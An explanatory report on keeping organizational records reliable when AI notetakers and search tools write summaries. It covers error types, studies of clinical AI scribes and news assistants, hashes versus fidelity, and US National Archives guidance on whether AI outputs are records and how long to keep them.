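# Keeping organizational records reliable when AI writes the summaries

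## What records are for and what changes when AI writes them

A record is information that an organization keeps as evidence of what it did or decided, or because law or business requires it. Records include board minutes, contracts, invoices and the email in which a manager accepts an offer. People used to write nearly all of them, but language models now write some, including summaries of meetings, digests of long documents and answers to questions typed into a company search box. An AI synthesis is any such text that a language model writes from source material, whether a recording or a set of documents. Staff circulate these texts, file them and later rely on them much as they would on a colleague's notes.

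The most familiar tool of this kind is the AI notetaker, which records, transcribes and summarizes a conversation. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) describes tools that deliver a recap and a to-do list within seconds after an hour-long video call ends.

The evidence on workplace AI use in general is better than the evidence on AI notetakers. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year as of August 2026, and 32% used it a few times a week or more. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, so these figures can be generalized to the workforce. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey in which 33.4% of employed US adults said a notetaker or transcription bot had been present in their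 work meetings. Another 22.4% could not say whether anyone had recorded them. A law firm commissioned the survey, which drew its 500 respondents from an online platform, so the 33.4% figure is a rough estimate.

Surveys find far fewer people running such tools than sitting in meetings with them. In a Gallup survey that Voronoi charted, 12% of employees who used AI at work used meeting assistants or transcription tools. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) put AI users at 40% to 45% of all US employees in mid-2025, so the 12% is about one employee in twenty. This need not conflict with the higher figure for people who sit in meetings with the tools, because the surveys are about a year apart and one person's notetaker records everybody on the call.

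### The supplier's $240,000

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a US company says in a meeting that the company could pay a supplier $240,000 if the legal team clears an indemnity clause, the part of a contract that settles who bears certain losses. An AI notetaker's summary of the meeting lists the payment as approved. The summary goes into the contract file, and the company's system deletes the recording after 60 days. The supplier sues nine months later.

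The summary has the right supplier and the right sum, but it leaves out a "could" and an "if", which changes the meaning of the sentence. This is a material error, one that would change a decision, a right, a duty or a sum of money if someone relied on it. It is also hard to spot, because the sentence looks normal to a reader who missed the meeting.

### Who reads a record

Most people who read a record of a meeting weren't there. They may be an auditor checking who authorized a payment, a new manager reading the contract file to learn what the last one promised, or a court determining what the company agreed to. The international standard for records management, ISO 15489-1 (ISO, 2016), lists benefits of good records that apply to all of these readers, including informed decisions, compliance with the law, support in litigation and the protection of corporate memory.

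The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, sent to federal agencies in August 2026, calls for policies that help officials and their successors to act, allow Congress to scrutinize the agency, and protect the rights of the government and of the people it affects. Agencies must also document the substantive decisions and commitments that their staff reach orally. This duty bears directly on AI notetakers, because a spoken decision survives only in memory until someone writes it down, and successors will then take the written account to be the decision. The National Archives therefore considers AI meeting summaries likely to be federal records if staff circulate them.

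Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material, except privileged material such as confidential advice from a lawyer. A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting material that may matter to an expected or current lawsuit. In the supplier's case, nobody expected a lawsuit during the first 60 days, so nobody issued a hold and the deletion went ahead.

The deletion was consistent with the usual advice. *AI Meeting Assistants* (Thomas and Pregasen, 2026), written by two lawyers for Holland & Knight, recommends short default retention periods with automatic deletion, longer ones where there is a business or legal need, and a clear procedure for suspending deletion under a legal hold. Their reasons are sound. A meeting that once survived only in memory may now exist as a recording, a transcript, a summary, a list of action items and an AI analysis. The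 other side in a lawsuit might obtain any of these in discovery, and they might contradict one another. But when a company deletes the recording and keeps the summary, any contradiction between the two is settled in favor of the summary, whether or not the summary was right.

### Four qualities, of which the summary has three

ISO names four qualities that make a record authoritative evidence of business. The table applies each to the summary in the contract file.

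| Quality | What ISO means by it | The summary in the contract file |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record is what it purports to be, and its stated author made or sent it at the stated time | Passes: system data show that the notetaker produced it on the day of the meeting |
| Reliability | People can trust the contents as a full and accurate account of the facts, and can act on them later | Fails: the manager set a condition, and the summary lists an approval |
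| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered | Passes: nobody has changed the file since the company stored it |
| Usability | People can find, retrieve, present and interpret it within a reasonable time | Passes: a search of the contract file brings it up at once |

(Had someone filed the summary as the manager's own minutes, it would fail on authenticity too.)

The summary fails only on the quality that depends on what happened in the meeting. A records system could automatically check most of what the other three depend on. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009) requires controls for the same four qualities in any electronic system that holds federal records, though it treats authenticity mainly as protection against unauthorized changes.

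When people wrote the records, organizations got a good deal of reliability from choosing who wrote them. ISO recommends that records be created at the time of the event or soon afterwards, either by individuals with direct knowledge of the facts or by systems that the organization routinely uses to conduct the transaction. An AI notetaker meets the timing recommendation better than any secretary could, but it is doubtful that it qualifies as either kind of creator. It has only a transcript, not direct knowledge of the facts. It may well be in routine use, but it describes decisions that other people made rather than conducting the transaction itself. A bank's payment system, by contrast, makes the transfers it logs, so its log can hardly differ from what happened.

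The 2016 text allows software to count as an "agent", its word for whoever is responsible for or involved in making and managing records, if the software routinely performs records processes. A tool may therefore take part in recordkeeping, but the text does not settle whether a tool's account of a conversation should be trusted as much as a witness's. ISO lists a specification on records management and AI as still under development, and DIN's *ISO/AWI TS 25280-1*, a project page at the German standards body, gives March 31, 2026 as the project's start date.

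### From the meeting to the file

The "if" could have been lost at several points between the manager's statement and the contract file. In the supplier's case, the model dropped it while writing the summary, but an organization that checks only the model will miss errors introduced at the other points.

Information can be lost at the first step, capture. A recording holds only what reached the microphone, so it may leave out the draft contract on the shared screen, a shake of the head, or the two minutes after the call when someone repeated the condition. Similarly, a set of source documents may be missing an amendment that nobody uploaded.

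Speech recognition then turns the sound into text and assigns each passage to a speaker. The transcript loses most of the tone and hesitation, and a misheard word or wrong speaker label in it looks the same as a correct one. If the model receives only the transcript, it cannot recover what the transcript lacks.

An AI search tool searches the organization's files, picks out a handful of passages and gives them to a model, which writes an answer from them. Suppose a contract gives a price on page 3 and a condition on that price on page 19. If the search returns only page 3, the answer will match that page but still be wrong about the contract. Many people now use AI to look things up, inside or outside company files. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that 49% of US employees who use AI at work use it for search or research.

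The model then writes the summary and has to leave out almost everything. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 50-minute meeting runs to about 7,500 words, and a one-page summary holds perhaps 400. Conditions, doubts and objections all take up space, and a sentence usually still reads well without them. The model may also add a fabrication, something that nothing in the source supports. *When every word is recorded*, by the law firm White & Case, warns that AI summaries may misstate or oversimplify key points, and that the recording, transcript, summary and formal minutes of one meeting can each differ in wording, attribution and tone. In a dispute, someone then has to decide which of the four is authoritative.

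When someone pastes an AI summary into an email, the label identifying it as AI-written and the link to the recording get left behind. Attendees who read the summary closely could still catch an error, but people who missed the meeting cannot. Tech.co's *Study* reports that 29% of workers in one survey had skipped a meeting because they assumed AI notes would cover it. The exact percentage deserves little weight, because the survey comes from Software Finder, a company that helps businesses choose software, and relies on self-reports from 1,000 full-time professionals. For anyone who skips a meeting for this reason, the summary is their only account of it.

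The last step is storage. The file gets a name, a date and a folder, but loses most of its provenance, which is the documentation of its sources, the system and settings that made it, and who changed or approved it. ISO treats a record as content plus metadata (data describing where the content came from and how people have managed it), so this context is part of the record. If a line in a contract file lists a payment as approved, with no trace of the transcript, the tool or any reviewer, it looks like a decision that somebody wrote down. An AI search tool can later retrieve that line as a source for a new answer, and the answer may be entirely faithful to it.

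### What a hash can prove

Organizations have strong tools for protecting files. The best known is the hash, also called a checksum or digital fingerprint. A program runs a fixed calculation over every byte of a file to produce a short value. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, whatever the length of the file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different value. The organization stores the value when it captures the file, then repeats the calculation later and compares the two. The Code of Federal Regulations states that a hash works "by indicating when a file has been corrupted or modified."

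Suppose the company in the supplier's case had hashed the summary when it stored it after the meeting, and the hash values still match nine months later. The company can now show, to a very high standard, that the summary in the contract file has not changed since then. This property is called integrity, and it is separate from fidelity, which is whether the content of a synthesis matches the content of its source. The hash cannot establish fidelity because it was calculated only from the summary. Hashing the recording as well would not establish fidelity either, because the two files have unrelated hash values and no calculation on those values can show whether the manager said "if". Someone has to compare the summary with the recording itself, and nobody can rebuild a deleted recording from its hash.

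An audit trail, a time-stamped log of who or what created, read, changed or deleted a record, has the same limit. In the supplier's case, it could show when the notetaker produced the summary, who filed it and when the system deleted the recording. Every entry would be true, but none would include the manager's condition.

Integrity controls can flag a correction as a problem. If an employee opened the file in the second month and changed "approved" to "conditional on legal review" without recording the change, the summary would become accurate but its hash would no longer match. ISO says organizations should decide in advance who may annotate a record, and should make every authorized addition or deletion visible and traceable. The correction then appears beside the original wording. But someone has to notice the error first, and a matching hash gives them no reason to check the summary.

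Standards for trustworthy storage mostly cover information after it enters a system, when a summary may already contain errors. ISO/TR 15801, a technical report on keeping electronic information trustworthy, explains how to demonstrate that what comes out of a system is a true and accurate reproduction of what went in (ISO, 2017). It expressly excludes how to judge whether the information was trustworthy before it entered the system, so a system that follows the report will still reproduce any errors in a stored summary.

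Scanning is an exception. When a US federal agency digitizes temporary paper records and wants to use the scans in place of the originals, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to capture all the information in the source, validate that the scans are good enough to replace the paper, and document how it did so. The rule binds agencies, not private companies, and it covers the conversion of paper and analog material, so it doesn't apply to an AI summary of a digital recording. A summary could not meet this standard even if the rule applied, because summaries leave information out. The company in the supplier's case still used a summary in place of the recording from day 60 onward.

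## How AI summaries misstate their sources, and how often

AI tools can introduce errors when they transcribe speech, summarize it or answer questions from files, and the errors from each stage have to be checked against a different source. A reviewer can catch a misheard word only by listening to the recording, a dropped condition by comparing the summary with the transcript, and an outdated answer only by checking the current version of the document. The table gives an invented example of each common error.

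| Stage | Error | In the source | In the AI's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Misheard word | "We can't pay before June." | "We can pay before June." |
| Transcription | Invented words | Eight seconds of silence | "Okay, let's go ahead with that." |
| Transcription | Wrong speaker | The supplier says that delivery is included. | The company's own buyer says that delivery is included. |
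| Summarizing | Omission | "The price is fine, but they missed two deadlines last year." | The price is acceptable. |
| Summarizing | Dropped condition or hedge | "We can probably start in May, if the permit arrives." | Work starts in May. |
| Summarizing | Proposal turned into a decision | "Should we think about a second supplier?" | Decision: appoint a second supplier. |
| Summarizing | Two speakers merged | Ana says the machine costs too much. Ben would buy it, but not this year. | Ana and Ben oppose the purchase because of its cost. |
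| Summarizing | Fabrication | Ben offers to send the contract and gives no date. | Ben will send the contract by Friday. |
| Answering from files | Superseded version | The 2026 policy requires two signatures above $50,000. The 2023 policy set the limit at $100,000. | Payments above $100,000 need two signatures. |
| Answering from files | Citation that does not support the claim | Clause 9 covers delivery times and nothing else. | Under clause 9, either side may leave on 30 days' notice. |

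### Misheard words and wrong speakers

Speech recognition software chooses the words that best fit both the sound and the surrounding words. When the sound is unclear, the software relies more on the surrounding words, so it tends to produce fluent text whether or not anyone said it. It transcribes rare names as ordinary words, and it can transcribe silence or rustling paper as a phrase.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, because many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to visits and draft the clinical notes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care") and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reports no fun. Readers would easily notice these errors, but they could miss "can" in place of "can't", which sounds similar and would be a much worse mistake in a contract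 file.

Speaker labels usually come from a separate step, called diarization, in which software groups stretches of speech by the sound of the voice. It is less accurate when people interrupt each other or share one microphone in a conference room. If a label is wrong, the model that writes the summary can correct it only from context.

A model can sometimes repair an earlier error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its note and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes made in translating the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 made in translating the clinician, probably because the clinician's own words were also on the recording in the language of the note.

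### What summarizing leaves out and adds

A transcript only has to match what people said. *For the record*, a review of speech tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a note also requires judging what is relevant and what can safely be left out. The recording doesn't contain that judgment, so the model supplies it from patterns in its training text. A Durham University account of three researchers' work on AI scribes compares a scribe to another clinician in the room, who selects information and brings assumptions, rather than to a stenographer.

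Those patterns help explain the errors in the table. An objection or condition mentioned only once takes up little of a transcript, so it looks minor. Many summary templates have headings for decisions and action items, and an empty heading looks like a failure, so a suggestion can end up under "Decisions". Related worries from two people fit more neatly into one sentence than into two. Action items normally have an owner and a deadline, so the model may fill in a deadline that nobody set.

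The University of California, Davis, measured several of these errors in a two-month pilot in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the rated notes, fabrications in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" (real information from the visit that the scribe wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person) in 9.3%. About two-thirds of the rated notes raised no concern, while 5.3% had an error that carried a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected.

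Some of the errors closely resemble the supplier's case. One note included an instruction to take a medicine for one month, although the physician had made continuing it conditional. Another listed a blood test in one week, but the physician wanted it one week before the next appointment. The scribe also listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's and attributed the clinician's remark about side effects to the patient. It fabricated an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

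Omissions were the most common error, but fabrications were more likely to be dangerous. Physicians gave one of the two highest severity ratings to 9 of the 41 fabrications and to 7 of the 64 omissions. Because these counts are small, the finding that fabrications were more often severe is more useful than the exact ratio between the two rates.

The true omission rate could be higher than 18%. The physicians rated notes of their own visits, typically about four hours later, without checking them against a transcript, so a remark that the scribe left out and the physician forgot would not count. But they counted anything missing that they would have included as an omission, so the rate may partly reflect personal habit. The participants were volunteers using one product. Business meetings also have more speakers and a less predictable format than clinic visits, so the percentages shouldn't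 be applied to them.

Ontario's purchasing agency in Canada tested more products, though less thoroughly, by asking vendors of AI scribes to submit unedited notes made from simulated recordings of medical conversations. According to *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*, the notes of all 20 approved vendors had some problem with accuracy or completeness. Nine vendors' tools fabricated patient information, 12 recorded something incorrectly and 17 missed key details about mental health. The fabrications included referrals for blood tests and therapy that nobody had made.

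All 20 could win approval because the accuracy of the notes counted for little in the scoring. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159. In Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), the consultant Will Falk objected that the tests covered 2024-era systems and that newer ones are better. His objection is a fair reason not to use the figures as a guide to current products, but it doesn't help the organizations that filed notes from the older systems.

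A smaller comparison of six primary-care AI scribes, *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, found that all six left something out and three made over-general statements. It found no errors in names or numbers, so all six would have passed a test that checked only those.

Outside medicine the evidence is thinner. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body that studies AI and society, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local councils about transcription tools. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the social workers were enthusiastic and many already saved time, but the institute found that councils were not fully assessing the risks of bias and fabrication. Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the most important finding for records, that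 the tools create new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), the institute's Imogen Parker still says the tools could be transformative if people review the output properly. Interviews can show that errors happen and which ones worry users, but they can't produce an error rate.

### Answers drawn from files

An AI search tool usually ranks passages by how well they match the question. An old policy and its replacement share most of their wording, so they match almost equally well, and the old one may come first. Unless the tool also filters by date or status, the model may never receive the current version. Citations can also be wrong, because the model may attach a source to a claim that came from another passage or from its training, and many tools don't check that the cited page contains the claim.

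The largest test of AI answers drawn from sources is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45%. Of all answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems.

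The sourcing figure includes answers that cited no source as well as answers whose source did not support the claim. Gemini accounts for much of the figure, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%.

Outdated information was one of the most common faults. Several assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. Another Copilot answer described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way, based on an article from 2006. The article may have been accurate when it was published, but an answer that repeated it faithfully would still be 19 years out of date.

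Quotations were also unreliable, with significant problems in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes. When a union leader said that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts", Perplexity put a smoother sentence about "drastic pay reductions" inside quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Changing a single word could also matter. ChatGPT said that a French politician lacked "experience", but the source had suggested a lack of "preparation".

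Company search works much like these assistants. It should benefit from searching a smaller collection that somebody controls, but that collection may also hold six drafts of the same contract, which makes the search harder. The news results suggest that questions whose answers keep changing carry the most risk. A significant issue other than sourcing appeared in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. A project's current budget resembles the death toll because the number keeps changing and the old values stay on file.

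Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure in July 2026, when the answers used to calculate it were more than a year old.

### Documents that AI edits again and again

Many workplace records are revised repeatedly, with each version becoming the source for the next. Staff may ask a model to update an action log every week, reorganize a contract tracker or add new decisions to a policy. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured what happens to documents when models edit them repeatedly.

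Their test uses edits that can be undone. In one case, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. The researchers ran ten round trips, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields and scored the results with software written for each field. In a recipe, for instance, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

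Across 19 models, documents lost half their score on average. The three best models lost about 25% on average, with Gemini 3.1 Pro finishing at 80.9 out of 100, Claude 4.6 Opus at 73.1 and GPT 5.4 at 71.5. Longer documents lost more. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and at 59.9 on documents ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from GPT 5.4's input raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving the models basic tools for editing files and running code did not help.

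About 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips in which the score fell by at least 10 points, while other rounds left the document almost perfect. With GPT 5.4, 13.9% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip, and 55.2% had at least one by the tenth. Someone who checks the first few updates closely, finds no errors and then stops checking will often miss a later failure.

This test measured editing, so it gives no error rate for summaries. The edits were also demanding. Splitting, merging and classifying caused more trouble than local changes, and adding one line to a log should be safer than reorganizing all of it. Still, anyone who builds a quarterly report from AI summaries is chaining one model output to another. In *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026) warn of a related danger: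 a model that summarizes several AI answers to the same question may blend conflicting details or smooth over distinctions that matter for compliance. Their method, developed at Meta, picks the answer that agrees best with the others and leaves its wording unchanged.

### Human note-takers

People also leave things out, misremember and write down what they expected to hear, so an AI error rate means little unless it is compared with a human one. The existing comparisons are from medicine, and their results conflict.

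The result least favorable to AI comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardized visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). Some recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two included accented speech, one had background noise, and one had both patient and clinician in masks. The Hospitalist reports that the AI tools did especially badly with the noise and the masks.

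*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, one by AI and one by a clinician, each pair from the same real appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They were better organized and more thorough but scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 out of 5 against 4.83. Eighteen pairs are too few to establish so small a gap, but the scores show that a note can earn a higher total while being less accurate, and good organization doesn't make up for a false statement in a record.

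The two results may differ more because of the clinicians than because of the AI. In the veterans' study, clinicians wrote from a recording, with no patient to look after. The clinicians in the 18 pairs wrote up their own appointments during ordinary work, and they left more out. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* also describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive-care documentation.

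Professional scribes, who attend medical visits to write them up, are the closest match to a secretary taking minutes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison by Morey and colleagues across 710 emergency visits. AI and human scribes produced notes of similar quality for adults, but the AI notes were worse for children. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* reports a modestly higher average score for physician-written notes, though the AI notes did not consistently score lower. An AI notetaker may therefore improve on a participant's hurried notes but still fall short of a dedicated human notetaker.

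### Why the rates do not add up to one number

Fabrication affected 45% of the Ontario vendors and 11.5% of the Davis notes. The two figures are compatible because the first is the share of vendors whose tool fabricated anything in any test, while the second is the share of individual notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* measured errors per data point, an even smaller unit. It tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories, and found 46 errors in 2,160 data points, or 2%. If a note contains 50 facts and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 64% of notes will contain at least one error. A vendor could then truthfully advertise 98% accuracy for a product that makes errors in most notes.

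Studies also differ in what they count as an error. *Beyond human ears* observes that among studies with hallucination rates of around 1% to 3%, some count only factual inaccuracies, while others add omissions and clinical inconsistencies. The broadcasters' 45% includes missing context and opinion presented as fact, which the Davis physicians were not asked to look for in that form. The journalists could also open the cited article, while most Davis physicians relied on their memory of the visit. Because of these differences, averaging the percentages would not give a meaningful error rate for any product or task.

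Tests of what a model knows can also cause confusion, because they don't measure whether a summary matches its source. TruthfulQA, which Fang and colleagues use alongside legal tasks and Meta's own data, has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. The model answers from memory, and a marker checks its answers against the facts. Fidelity has to be checked against the source instead. A model could score perfectly on general knowledge and still leave every condition out of its summary of a transcript. A summary can also be true but unfaithful. Suppose a manager tells a meeting that a contract ends in March, when it ends in May. A faithful summary would give the date as March. Changing it to May would make the date correct but misstate the meeting, and would hide the manager's mistake from anyone who later needs to know why the company missed a deadline.

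### Which errors have become rarer

The BBC tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and again in mid-2025, which provides the clearest comparison over time. According to the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers and differed slightly in method. The first used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free versions, so the drop may understate the improvement.

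Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the number without a direct link to any source fell from 25 to one. Accuracy improved much less: 31% of answers had significant accuracy problems in the first round and 25% in the second. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, but it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times. Refusals, from which users can at least see that something is missing, fell from 13 to one in the BBC's count.

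Editing has improved faster. Laban and colleagues found that the final score for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later. Companies have since released newer models, which probably do better still. The clinical work doesn't show whether summaries now drop fewer conditions or invent fewer tasks, because the Davis pilot and the Ontario exercise each tested 2024 products only once.

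The kind of damage has changed along with the amount. In the editing test, weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the best models did so mostly by altering it. Alterations can be harder to notice, because a deleted clause can leave a gap in the numbering or make a contract two pages shorter, while changing 60 days to 30 does neither.

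## Deciding which AI outputs are records and how long to keep them

An organization that deletes the source of an AI summary loses its best chance of finding a figure the AI changed. Most organizations wrote their deletion rules before they had AI notetakers. To apply those rules, someone has to decide whether an AI output is a record, find out how long it must be kept, and work out what else can be deleted once it is filed.

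### Whether the output is a record

The most detailed US guidance is the National Archives memo on AI materials, sent to federal agencies on August 21, 2026. In the covering notice, *Memorandum to Federal Agency Records Officers*, acting chief records officer Fischer (2026) limits the memo's scope to the Federal Records Act, the law on what agencies must document and keep. The memo doesn't cover privacy, security or the handling of evidence in lawsuits. It applies to a lot of activity, since the government had more than 3.4 million AI users in May 2026, according to an official cited in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. The memo doesn't bind private companies, but they face the same questions.

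Under the memo, using an AI tool does not by itself create a federal record. The Act's definition requires that the agency made or received the information in the course of public business, and that it preserved the information, or has good reason to, as evidence of its activities or because the content is useful. An answer that sits only on a chatbot company's servers may not meet even the first requirement. The agency has not necessarily "received" it until someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.

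The National Archives lists six circumstances that bear on the decision:

- staff used the material in official business;
- someone relied on it in making a decision;
- staff circulated it;
- the agency integrated it into its own systems;
- the agency had control of it;
- the agency has a legal or business duty to keep it.

The memo doesn't assign weights to the six circumstances. Its opening page joins four of them with "or", while the full list joins all six with "and". Agencies shouldn't treat the list as six requirements because, in the memo's examples, a meeting summary that staff circulate is likely to be a record whether or not anyone relied on it. Each agency makes the final decision based on its own needs and practices. The table shows how the memo sorts the most common materials.

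| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | Staff circulate it, or it serves as the official account | One person keeps it as a memory aid |
| Prompt | Someone saves it in an agency system and circulates it or uses it for official purposes | The user keeps it only for personal convenience |
| Answer or draft | Someone saves it in an agency system and uses it in official business | Nobody acts on it |
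| Audit trail | The agency captures it and uses it, for example in an investigation | A user keeps it to look back on, or it just stays in the AI system |
| Software | The agency wrote it, paid for its creation or heavily modified it | It is a standard product such as Gemini or ChatGPT |

By default, some AI notetakers email their summary to everyone invited as soon as the call ends. A summary intended as a private memory aid can therefore become a likely federal record before anyone has read it.

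In the memo, "audit trail" mostly means the log of a user's queries and the results. Whether that log is a record depends on how people use it. In one of the memo's scenarios, an employee switches on the log while exploring topics for a white paper, then chooses a different topic and never uses the research, so the log is probably not a record. In another, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform, and the security department pulls one employee's log to investigate possible misuse. That extract is a record, and the agency's filing plan puts it in the investigation's case file.

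Prompts can be evidence of how someone did a job. For example, an agency may have to describe in a formal declaration how it searched for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act. If staff used AI for the search, the agency may require them to save the prompts in the case file.

This scheme has a gap for outputs that nobody saves. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether to renew a contract, follows its advice and closes the window. The official relied on the answer in a decision, which counts toward its being a record, but the memo's list of likely records includes only saved outputs. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies effectively shield their decisions from oversight if they don't create records of their AI interactions. An agency could answer that it never kept notes of every web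 search or corridor chat either, and that it still has to document the decision itself. That answer works when an official only looked up a phone number, but it is much weaker when the chatbot supplied the reasons for the decision, because a file that omits them doesn't explain why the agency acted.

No law like the Act covers all of a private company's papers, so much depends on the company's own policies. The law firm Reed Smith recommends a similar test based on an output's substance and use, including whether someone relied on it in a decision or put it into a final product. Because the same prompt can produce materially different answers, it can be unclear which version is official. Reed Smith advises saving final work in a designated repository and not treating the AI tool as the place to keep records.

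### Which schedule applies

A retention schedule is an approved list of how long an organization keeps each kind of record and what happens to it afterwards. A federal agency can't destroy a record until a schedule approved by the National Archives allows it. Material that isn't a record needs no schedule, so an employee who decides something isn't a record can delete it the same day.

AI summaries have no special retention schedule. If AI drafts an email, the agency applies its schedule for email, and if AI writes a final report, it applies the schedule for that type of report. In the memo's words, "The fact that AI was used is secondary." This makes sense, because a contract dispute can arise just as late whether a person or a model took the notes. But a poor summary in a contract file can then stay there as long as the contract does.

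The National Archives publishes General Records Schedules for records that many agencies have in common. These schedules don't yet cover an agency's policies on using AI or datasets it manages solely for training AI, so the agency needs its own schedule for those.

Many AI outputs will be one of two kinds of short-lived record, transitory or intermediary. An agency needs a transitory record for only a short time, generally less than 180 days, and doesn't need it for legal or financial obligations or as evidence of a decision. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives to-do lists and one-off database queries as possible examples. An AI notetaker's reminder to book a room would also qualify, but an email documenting a spoken commitment would not, however short it is.

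An intermediary record exists to help create a later one. Rough calculations and dictation recordings are examples, and so are some recordings of meetings.

### Whether the recording can go once the summary exists

The August memo defines an intermediary record as one "used in the creation of a subsequent record" and lets agencies destroy it once the later record exists. Nearly every recording made by an AI notetaker would fit that definition. An agency could delete the recording seconds after the call, leaving the summary as the only evidence of what people said.

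The schedule that actually authorizes the deletion is narrower. Item 020 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers only records that "exist for the sole purpose of creating a subsequent record". The agency must also not need them to meet a legal or financial duty, or to make, review or document a decision. Even then, the agency has to wait until the final record exists or until it has no more business use for the intermediary one, "whichever is later". The memo leaves out all three limits in its one-line account of item 020. A records officer who worked only from the memo could delete recordings that the schedule protects. (The supplier's summary went wrong in much the same way, by shortening a text and losing its conditions.)

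The National Archives applied item 020 to meetings in its answers to agencies' questions, last updated in June 2023. A recording can be intermediary if staff have "fully transcribed" it, or if the agency made it specifically to produce "detailed meeting minutes" and the minutes now exist. Recordings that the agency did not make for transcription don't qualify, and recordings of interrogations or interviews don't either.

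These answers don't mention AI, and both phrases are awkward to apply to its output. Software may transcribe every minute of a meeting and still write "can" for "can't", so it is unclear whether the recording counts as "fully transcribed". A one-page summary of a 50-minute meeting is hard to call detailed minutes.

The greater danger comes from applying the rule twice. An agency deletes the recording because it has a transcript, then deletes the transcript because it has a summary. Each deletion looks authorized, but only about 400 of the original 7,500 words remain. The case for deleting the transcript is weaker than the case for deleting the recording. According to the same answers, item 020 doesn't cover early versions that contain evidence of decision-making missing from the final record, and paper forms used for data entry qualify only if all the significant information on them has reached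 the electronic system. A transcript that contains "if the legal team clears it" should not qualify when the summary says "approved".

The schedule's rule on recordings excludes records that are *required* as evidence of decisions. A stricter reading, which excluded every recording containing such evidence, would leave the rule with almost nothing to cover, because almost every meeting recording contains some. An agency doesn't require the recording if accurate minutes contain the same evidence, but it does if the minutes leave out a condition. Whether the agency may delete the recording therefore depends on whether the summary is faithful, which the agency can't know until someone compares the two. The schedule doesn't expressly require this comparison, which is its main weakness for AI summaries.

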